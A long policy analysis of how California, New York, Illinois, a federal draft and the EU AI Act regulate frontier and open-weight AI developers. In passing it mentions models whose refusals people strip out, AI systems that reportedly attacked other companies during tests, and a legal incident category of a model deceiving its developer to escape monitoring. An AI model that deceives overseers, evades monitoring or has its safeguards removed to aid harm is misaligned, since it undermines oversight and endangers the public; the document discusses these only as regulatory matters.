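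| Lower tier | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations and over $50 million revenue |
| Upper tier also needs | over $500 million revenue | over $500 million revenue | over $500 million revenue | over $500 million revenue |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Published safety framework | upper tier | upper tier | upper tier | upper tier |
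| Outside audits | none | none | yearly, upper tier | every six months, upper tier |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, upper tier only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, upper tier only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day, both tiers |

All four measures also require a transparency report at release. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. New York and the federal draft keep California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. That is a short time for a small company, although incidents this serious should be rare.

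New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years, and to share the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the duties could grow without new legislation. One clause penalizes failure to file the statement, but it refers back to filings that the same section requires only from large frontier developers. Its wording could still worry a researcher who runs a downloaded model, because it covers "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York, and the act never defines "large frontier model".

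The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A closed service's developer could block New York customers, though few would want to. Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot stop people from running them there, so an open-weight developer above the threshold has no practical way to avoid coverage.

### What the federal draft would change for open weights

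The federal draft refers to open weights more directly than the California or New York law does. It requires a developer to publish a new transparency report after a "substantial modification". The draft gives "releasing a model weight" as an example, if the release requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access to a model and later published its weights would probably have to report twice. This is reasonable, since publishing the weights changes the risks.

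The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is a more serious problem. It includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that, unlike the state laws, the draft does not require actual harm. People routinely strip the refusals out of open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "abliterated" models. Read literally, the definition would require a developer to report every such model it discovered. The developer of a closed model would also have to report successful attacks on its safeguards, but it could fix the weakness, while an open-weight developer would have to keep reporting a failure it could not fix.

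The penalties make this worse for mid-sized companies because the draft applies them to both tiers. A company with $60 million in annual revenue that was 30 days late with one report could owe up to $30 million, while California would not fine it at all.

The draft also omits the clause that protects fine-tuners in California. An entity above the revenue floor is a frontier developer if it "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and the draft doesn't mention how much computing power the entity itself must have used. Under this wording, a company with $60 million in revenue might count as having trained a frontier model if it spent $600 fine-tuning someone else's. The counting rule refers to changes made by the model's own developer, which favours a narrower reading, and the sponsors are very unlikely to have meant to cover a $600 project. Adding California's clause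 would remove the ambiguity.

Other parts of the draft are more favorable to open developers. For weapons, it counts only the risk of a model giving help that is "not publicly available". Unlike California, it doesn't require the public source to be something other than a foundation model, so a developer could argue that an earlier open-weight release had already made the same help public. This is closer to NTIA's idea of marginal risk.

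The auditors would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the Illinois audits test compliance. A large company that publishes weights could cite the research they make possible, but an auditor might equally conclude that the company should have kept the weights private.

Two further provisions of the bill might directly help independent researchers and programmers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, one would write into law a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. The other would require large frontier developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work.

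### Preemption and the position in December 2026

California's law is the only one of the four in force. New York's and Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois' framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). No company has yet had to undergo an audit under any of these laws.

The federal draft has no legal force. Its sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In June many observers thought it unlikely to clear committee or pass the House, partly because some in industry and Congress opposed it (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, 2026). There is no sign that it has advanced since.

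The draft's most contested part is preemption, by which a federal law overrides state laws. For three years, the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still apply general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and rules on how people use or deploy AI. The new federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an earlier and much broader preemption measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

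The Forum expects the draft to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most, but it may not preempt all their provisions. A transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, so a state could defend that duty as a rule about deployment. The draft's exception for deployment also covers distribution, which includes publishing weights. A state might therefore lose its power over training but keep its power over open releases. This could leave closed developers better protected than open ones, which is a concern for supporters of open models who want preemption to protect them.

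SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, but no federal law currently does.

### A university group, a nonprofit laboratory and a start-up

A university group that fine-tunes published models or trains small ones has no duties in California because its own compute is far below the threshold. In New York it has a second protection, because the RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. This exemption doesn't cover a professor's start-up or a university in Boston, so both would have to rely on the compute threshold. California has no exemption for universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

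At today's scale of academic work, the exemption has almost no practical effect. It would matter if a university trained a frontier model, which would cost about $100 million at the price assumed earlier. A large private university can take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If all of that counts as gross revenue, which SB 53 does not define, the university would be in California's upper tier with Google. The federal draft is riskier for such a university because its wording on fine-tuning is loose. On the broadest reading, a wealthy university that fine-tuned one frontier model would have to publish a framework and be audited every six months.

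A nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models in full does much larger training runs. By the usual formula, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, so none of the four measures would apply to the laboratory. If it kept building on the same model, it would have to track the total compute, because later training counts along with the original run.

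If the laboratory crossed 10^26 operations, its nonprofit status would not exempt it from SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would fall in the lower tier in both states unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. The transparency report would add little work, since the laboratory already publishes far more about its models. The federal draft would cover the laboratory only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, and the draft does not specify whether donations count.

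Suppose the start-up has $20 million in revenue and uses investors' money to train a model as large as the one in the SB 1047 example (1.2 × 10^26 operations, or about $120 million), then publishes the weights. The final text of SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on this company, because they depended on the cost of training rather than the developer's revenue. SB 53 requires the start-up to publish a transparency report, report incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk and protect its safety staff. From January it will also have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, but neither New York nor Illinois will require a framework or an audit from it. The federal draft would require nothing, since the company's revenue is below $50 million.

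This is good news for people who want the weights, but it also means that a company can publish a model as large as those of the biggest developers without having to test it for dangerous capabilities first. The California Legislature's findings in SB 53 accept that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. Revenue is a sensible way to judge whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. It is also an unreliable measure of wealth for a company funded by investors.

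The start-up's position could also change quickly. If its revenue passed $500 million in a calendar year, it would become a large frontier developer in California on 1 January of the following year, with no grace period. Its framework would have to cover all its frontier models, including those whose weights it had already published and could no longer alter. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought control of the start-up, the buyer's revenue would count too, and the start-up would also become a large frontier developer.

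If Congress passed the federal draft as written, the start-up would still face no federal requirements at its present size, and the states could no longer enforce rules on how it developed its model. For three years, it could publish the weights without filing anything, unless the states' transparency-report requirements survived as rules on deployment.

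## What the EU AI Act requires, and its open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act covers much smaller models than the American laws do. Its basic duties start at around 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, and apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Stricter duties start at 10^25. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties, but only below the higher threshold.

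The duties fall on a model's "provider". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines this as any person, company, public authority or other body that develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, whether or not it charges for it. An American laboratory that lets Europeans download its weights can therefore be a provider. A state university can be one too, although it could have argued that SB 1047 did not apply to it.

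### The two thresholds

The Act defines a GPAI model as one with "significant generality", without giving a numerical threshold. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 as the typical amount of computation for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

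The figure is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 operations to play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech does not count if that is all it does well. A smaller model can count if its abilities are exceptionally broad. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them would be risky for a small developer.

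The compute threshold is rough. The largest Olmicro model, trained with 8.5 × 10^22 operations, falls just below it and SmolLM3 falls above it, although these two small research models have almost the same benchmark scores.

The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold. It presumes that any model above the threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Notice is often due before training starts, because companies plan their computing in advance.

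A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations today might therefore have a decent case, because the leading companies use many times as much. It would bear the burden of proof and have to meet all the duties while the Commission decided. It could not argue that its safeguards make a powerful model safe enough to leave the category.

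### Duties at each level

| Duty | Other GPAI model | Free and open-source GPAI model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
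| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Notifying the Commission | no | no | yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | no | no | yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | no | no | yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | no | no | yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | no | no | yes |

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the technical documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider keeps it in case the AI Office or national authorities ask to see it. The copyright policy must explain how the provider follows EU copyright law, including how it detects and respects "reservations of rights", by which copyright owners opt their work out of data mining.

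The summary of training content follows a template from the AI Office. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page form in three parts. The first covers the provider and the model. The second lists the sources of data, such as public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data (data that another model generated). The third covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

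According to the guidelines, open-source providers keep these two duties because a model's weights do not reveal much about the training data, or whether the provider had the right to use it. By contrast, publishing the weights, architecture and instructions already discloses much of what the documentation would contain. The summary mainly serves copyright owners, but it could also help researchers, since most open-weight releases lack the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

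### Which licences qualify

To get the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The provider does not have to publish training code or data, so the Act's definition of "free and open-source" is looser than the Open Source Initiative's, and many open-weight models can qualify.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies with many users to get separate permission. The provider may ask for credit or require people to share modified versions under the same terms. It may also forbid particular dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly single out groups of users. The Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow such restrictions.

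The provider may not charge for the model either, and the European Commission interprets charging broadly. A provider loses the exemption if it gives the model to academics for free but charges companies, makes users buy support, or offers the model only on its own website with advertisements. It may sell optional support or premium versions, as long as the basic model stays free and usable without them.

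Collecting personal data from people who want the model also counts as charging, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. Many developers on Hugging Face ask for a name and email address before allowing a download. A laboratory that does this to screen out misuse should keep the exemption, but one that does it to count users for a grant application might lose it.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

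The exemption rests on the idea that open models are already transparent, so it removes only the duties to supply information and to have a representative who deals with the authorities. The duties for systemic-risk models mostly concern testing for dangers and reducing them, and a developer does neither by publishing weights. A provider may also find it harder to meet its obligations after an open release, so the authorities especially want early notice of one, according to Recital 112 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles).

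Some of these duties work poorly for open-weight models. A provider must keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is in use, even though it cannot patch downloaded copies. The Commission can require a provider to recall a model, but recalling open weights could mean little more than removing the official download.

The problem is similar to SB 1047's, although the Act does not require a developer to be able to shut down copies held by others. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sensibly requires companies that sign it to secure a model's weights against theft only until they publish them.

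### Research, until publication

Article 2 of the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A university group that keeps its model to itself therefore does not become a provider, however much compute it uses.

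Publishing the weights puts most of this protection in doubt. The guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and they treat the uploader, not the hosting site, as the provider. The group could still argue that it developed the model solely for research, but this is hard to maintain if the licence lets anyone build a commercial product on the model. A research-only licence would support the argument better, but it would disqualify the model from the open-source exemption, so the group would have neither protection if the argument failed.

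The group has a better argument in the definition of making a model available on the market, which requires supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". A doctoral student who posts weights alongside a paper is hardly doing that. The guidelines do not explain how the phrase applies to universities and call for a case-by-case assessment. Recital 109 also supports the student's case, since under it people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes need not comply. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and does not create an exemption by itself.

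Most academic groups are protected more simply, because their models are too small to reach the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the consultation draft with the final guidelines, shows that the Commission originally considered a much lower threshold of 10^22 operations. The largest Olmicro model would have exceeded that.

The Commission had based the draft partly on models that academic groups and research nonprofits had trained purely for research. It later decided that these didn't represent the models the Act should cover, and raised the threshold tenfold. The increase probably helped small research groups more than the research exclusions do, because a group below the threshold normally doesn't have to argue about what counts as commercial.

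### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

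Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the one-third limit is about 1.3 × 10^25. A university group that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical text would use about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the limit. To become a provider, it would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $13 million at the price assumed earlier of one dollar per 10^18 operations.

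The test is relative so that it treats large and small models alike. Training and fine-tuning both take less compute when the model is small, so at any size a modifier has to use about a third as much data as the original developer to reach the limit. The projects most likely to come near it are those that retrain an older model on hundreds of billions of tokens, perhaps to teach it a neglected language.

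If a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other GPAI model. If Meta had not disclosed how much compute Llama 3.1 405B took, the limit for fine-tuning it would be about a quarter of what it is now, which is still far more than any academic group needs.

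Modifiers who exceed the limit on an ordinary GPAI model have to document only the modification, and their copyright policy and summary have to cover only the new data. Those who exceed it on a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and take on all the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

Like the compute threshold in SB 1047, the test misses dangerous changes that take little compute. Someone who strips the refusals from a model uses very little, so they do not become a provider. The guidelines place duties on people who make large modifications partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such changes. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards from an open-weight model.

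### Olmo, Llama and two European models

Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 shows how the exemption works for a nonprofit. Training a model of this size passes 10^23 operations after about 520 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use, but reaching 10^25 would take 52 trillion. Olmo 3 is therefore almost certainly a GPAI model without systemic risk, and its Apache 2.0 licence and free weights satisfy the conditions of the exemption.

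If Ai2 counts as placing the model on the market, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it does not need a representative in the EU. The summary should be easy to write because Ai2 publishes the data itself. Copyright may cause more trouble, because copyright owners can more easily find their work in open data.

A larger nonprofit model might lose the exemption. The 100-billion-parameter model in the previous section's example takes 9 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a tenth of the American threshold but nine-tenths of the European one. Suppose the laboratory also trains it on 6 trillion tokens of synthetic text, generated by a model of the same size. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 1.2 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. The guidelines count this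 compute, even for text that the laboratory discards, unless the text is publicly accessible. The laboratory could therefore stay below the threshold by publishing the text.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so it is an ordinary GPAI model. Its licence requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for separate permission. The guidelines specifically disqualify licences that restrict use in this way from the open-source exemption, so Meta must supply the full documentation. For some later models, Meta's licence excludes European developers altogether. A researcher who downloads Llama 3.1 takes on no duties by doing so.

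An open-source licence that met the Act's conditions would not exempt the 405-billion-parameter version, because training it took more than 10^25 operations. Meta released both versions before 2 August 2025, when the duties began, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025 under Apache 2.0, comes fairly close to the systemic-risk threshold. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It qualifies for the exemption, which also spares its developers from appointing an EU representative, as they would otherwise have to because Switzerland is outside the EU. Training a 120-billion-parameter successor on the same amount of text would take 1.08 × 10^25 operations. That would exceed the threshold, so the developers would have to test the model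 for systemic risks and report incidents, as OpenAI does. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the computing would cost about $11 million, which a national research project could afford.

Mistral's Large 4 is harder to classify. It has a trillion parameters, but the formula counts only the active ones in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would pass 10^25 operations if it had 83 billion active parameters. Even if Large 4 has fewer, the Commission could designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its abilities.

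### What open-source groups obtained, and who signed the Code

In 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the Act, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and several other organisations published a joint paper on open-source AI. They asked lawmakers to make clear that developers would not take on duties merely by sharing open-source components in public repositories. They also asked them to let researchers run limited tests in real-world conditions and to set requirements for large models that took account of open-source development.

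They got part of this. The Act frees open-source providers from the documentation duties, and the higher GPAI threshold excludes many research models altogether. But the Commission still treats uploading a model as placing it on the market, and the exclusion for pre-release research does not cover real-world testing. An open licence also does not reduce a provider's duties once its model poses systemic risk.

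The Code of Practice gives providers a ready-made way to show compliance. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to systemic-risk models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If a company signs, the Commission mainly checks whether it is following the Code and may reduce a fine in view of its commitments. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

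Small firms get some flexibility but no general exemption. Recital 109 calls for simplified ways for them to comply, and the Code's safety chapter includes this principle and lets them ask the AI Office for help evaluating models. The guidelines also offer particular consideration to a company that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, which could help a start-up with its first large release.

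The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so every company with a turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million maximum. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine, but the maximum may still worry small developers.

Meta refused to sign the Code, PPC Land reported in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They also include Mistral, which publishes model weights, so doing that does not in itself prevent a company from signing.

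### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five public summaries of training content, none from a major provider.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more companies had published summaries. The lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin, includes two researchers who co-wrote the January count.

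It gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. Many providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and none listed the individual websites they crawled themselves. Researchers who want to study training data will therefore learn far less from these summaries than from a release like Olmo 3.

Among Chinese developers, the laboratory found a summary from MiniMax but none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Xiaomi, although all had recently released models. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and they must publish a summary even if they qualify for the open-source exemption.

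The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

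According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked for the missing summaries and an account of how they follow copyright law.

The best-known safety cases so far involve closed models. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their systems attacked other companies during tests. Several Chinese companies also received requests.

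The requests do not mean that the Commission has found a breach. In October it was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48, and there is no sign that it has fined anyone over an open-weight model. If a company keeps refusing to publish a summary, the Commission can go beyond a fine and restrict the model's availability in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists this among the powers the Commission gained in August. Restricting an open-weight model would mainly affect European researchers who had not yet downloaded it.

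## The case that the rules disadvantage open developers

Some supporters of open models argue that frontier rules favour closed companies even when the rules are the same for everyone. Their argument has four steps:

1. Independent research and competition depend on capable models whose weights anyone can download.
2. Frontier rules assume that a developer still controls its model after release, as a closed company does.
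3. A developer that publishes weights gives up this control. It therefore cannot meet some of the duties, and can meet others only at greater legal risk than its closed competitors.
4. Developers will therefore keep their most capable models closed, and researchers will depend on whatever access a few companies choose to sell.

Ben Brooks, who writes about AI policy, comes closest to making the whole argument in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Other advocates defend parts of it and disagree about which duties they could accept. The second step matters most, because a duty that doesn't require control over a model after its release should be about as easy for open developers to meet as for closed ones.

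### From licensing proposals to the "regulatory cliff"

The argument took shape in 2023 in response to proposals stricter than the American laws that followed. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, suggested that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their developers. Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, replied in July with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). It compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Howard argued that if a law demanded such a guarantee, companies would have to keep their models on their own servers and offer the public only a restricted service. The developer of an open model could not give the same assurance as the developer of an approved closed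 one, even if both models had been trained identically, because anyone could fine-tune the open model. Howard expected this to concentrate power dangerously in the few companies with full access.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from later that year, was milder. Its signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones, and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. They did not oppose any particular duty, and acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. More than 1,800 people signed, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Mensch of Mistral.

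Another signatory, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that he and LeCun wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, but not the underlying models. He called the reporting requirements the EU was planning for foundation-model developers "onerous", and accused some companies of exaggerating AI's risks because they did not want to compete with open source.

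Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, urged the US government in March 2024 to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models. The fight over SB 1047 then moved the argument from licensing to liability. By August 2025 Brooks worried about state bills that would make frontier developers liable for other people's misuse or modification of their models. Many of these bills exempted cheap or small models, which Brooks thought created a "regulatory cliff" because an open developer that crossed the threshold could suddenly face liability of unknown size, with no clear way to comply.

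The most prominent recent statement of this case is a letter from technology companies, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. A week earlier, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the release led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Twenty-five organisations signed the first version of the letter. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of them have a financial interest in the issue. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if more organisations run their own models.

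The letter opposes a prohibition on open weights and "premature restrictions" on them, but names no law or duty that would amount to either. Anthropic, which did not sign, replied three days later that it had never advocated a ban. Fear of such restrictions has some basis, though, because according to Brooks, members of both parties in Congress have repeatedly introduced proposals that would allow open release only for low-risk frontier models, and only under licence.

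The case for openness also changed between the essay and the letter. Brooks argued that the evidence of serious risk was thin and that even the best models of 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, the companies assumed that attackers use advanced AI and argued that defenders need comparably strong models. The later argument is probably stronger, since it would still hold if the models were proven dangerous.

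### Why researchers want capable weights

The argument starts with an economic point from the companies' letter, that universities, start-ups and public institutions can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. According to Brooks, by August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Many of these are probably lightly altered or compressed copies, so the totals overstate the amount of research, but they show that many people want to modify models.

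Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, gives a good example of what open developers can do. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B responded that they were a complete lie. Someone fine-tuned it into Dolphin, using about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and Dolphin's response described the detention of an estimated one million people or more. A customer of a closed service could have made such a change only if the company allowed it.

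The example supports a claim about capable models, but not the stronger claim about the most capable ones. A researcher who wants to remove censorship or add a neglected language can usually work with weights that are several months behind the best. Frontier weights matter most to start-ups competing with the leading companies and to safety researchers studying behaviour that appears only in the strongest models. Brooks would object to any permanent gap, because everyone who needed the best model would still have to rent it.

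### Four duties that seem to need control

Whether an open developer can comply depends on the duty. The table covers four that advocates often have in mind.

| Duty | An open-weight developer can | It cannot | Enacted laws with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misuse | watch its own service and read public reports | see what people do with private copies | EU, for systemic-risk models |
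| Reporting incidents | report what it learns | learn as much as a closed developer | California, New York and Illinois; EU, for systemic-risk models |
| Withdrawing a model | remove the official download | delete or disable other people's copies | EU, if the Commission asks |
| Answering for others' changes | test what fine-tuning brings out before release | prevent or undo the changes | no express duty in California or New York; EU risk duties may cover foreseeable changes |

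An open developer cannot watch or suspend the people who run private copies of its model, and California does not require it to. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, and monitoring users is not among them. The closest subject is how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company may choose its own methods. But it must then follow them, so an open developer that borrowed a closed competitor's promise to suspend anyone who misused its model could be liable for up to $1 million for failing to do so.

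The EU asks for more. The Act requires developers to keep assessing and reducing a model's systemic risks, and the Code of Practice also expects signatories to monitor the model after release. An open developer can still assess the risks, because it has the weights and can test them against new fine-tuning methods. But if it finds a risk this way, it can do little to reduce it beyond publishing a warning or a safer version.

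Reporting incidents is much easier than monitoring for them, because the reporting deadlines in California and New York depend on what the developer knows. Neither state's law requires developers to look for incidents, whereas the EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and report them.

New York's governor anticipated the problem of modified copies in her memo on signing the RAISE Act. The memo, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, mentions reports about models "modified by an unaffiliated third party" and allows the developer to describe the limits of its knowledge. This suggests that she expected developers to report incidents involving such models, which the statute leaves unclear. The New York State Assembly's amending bill (2026) does not contain her allowance, but developers hardly need it, because the required report is brief and they may correct it later. It must give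 the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company's internal use was involved.

New York's 72-hour deadline would be the harder part for an open developer. If a newspaper reported that criminals had used a fine-tuned model in a fatal attack, the developer would have to work out quickly whether that model derived from its own. The companies concede in their letter that modified versions are "difficult to trace".

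On the other hand, two of the four kinds of incident are very unlikely to arise with downloaded copies. One is injury or death following unauthorised access to the weights or modification of them, but an open licence authorises everyone to obtain and modify them. The other is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but the developer does not monitor copies on other people's computers. An open developer may therefore have fewer incidents to report than a closed one.

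The control argument is strongest for withdrawal and recall. Neither California nor New York requires them, but Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawing means stopping further supply, while recalling means getting back or disabling what users already have. An open developer can withdraw a model by taking down its official copy and asking hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A closed developer can do both by switching off its servers.

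Article 93 has no separate rule for open weights. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which a provider could explain what is feasible, and a fine for failing to delete copies from other people's computers would be hard to justify. Even so, a cautious lawyer would notice that an order to recall a systemic-risk model is simple for closed developers to obey and impossible for open ones.

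SB 53 and New York's law omit SB 1047's duty of care over what others do with a model, but they don't give developers immunity. SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so a victim could still sue a developer for negligence. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm, but doesn't guarantee that the argument will succeed.

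Regulators can also rewrite a duty about third parties so that open developers can comply with it. The EU's Code of Practice requires most signatories to forbid copyright infringement in their terms of use, but open-source developers only have to warn users against it in the model's documentation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The third draft exempted open-source developers completely, so the final version is a little stricter, but they can still comply without monitoring users.

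### Publishing a plan needs no control

Defenders of the laws object to the second step of the argument because a developer can publish a safety plan or a test result without controlling the model afterwards. California and New York require the transparency report before or at release, when an open developer still has the only copies. The safety framework describes the company's own procedures, and the Illinois audits will check whether the company followed them. These are the main duties in the three state laws, so the second step is false for most of what American states now require.

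Advocates of open models can still argue that the rules expose open developers to more legal risk. Suppose two large companies each find that their model, without its safeguards, could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The closed company can report that its filters block such requests and that it monitors attempts to bypass them. The open company has to assume somebody will remove its model's safeguards, so it must either describe a serious remaining risk or explain why the risk is acceptable. Both companies have met the same duty, but the open company has published a document that would be very useful to anyone suing it.

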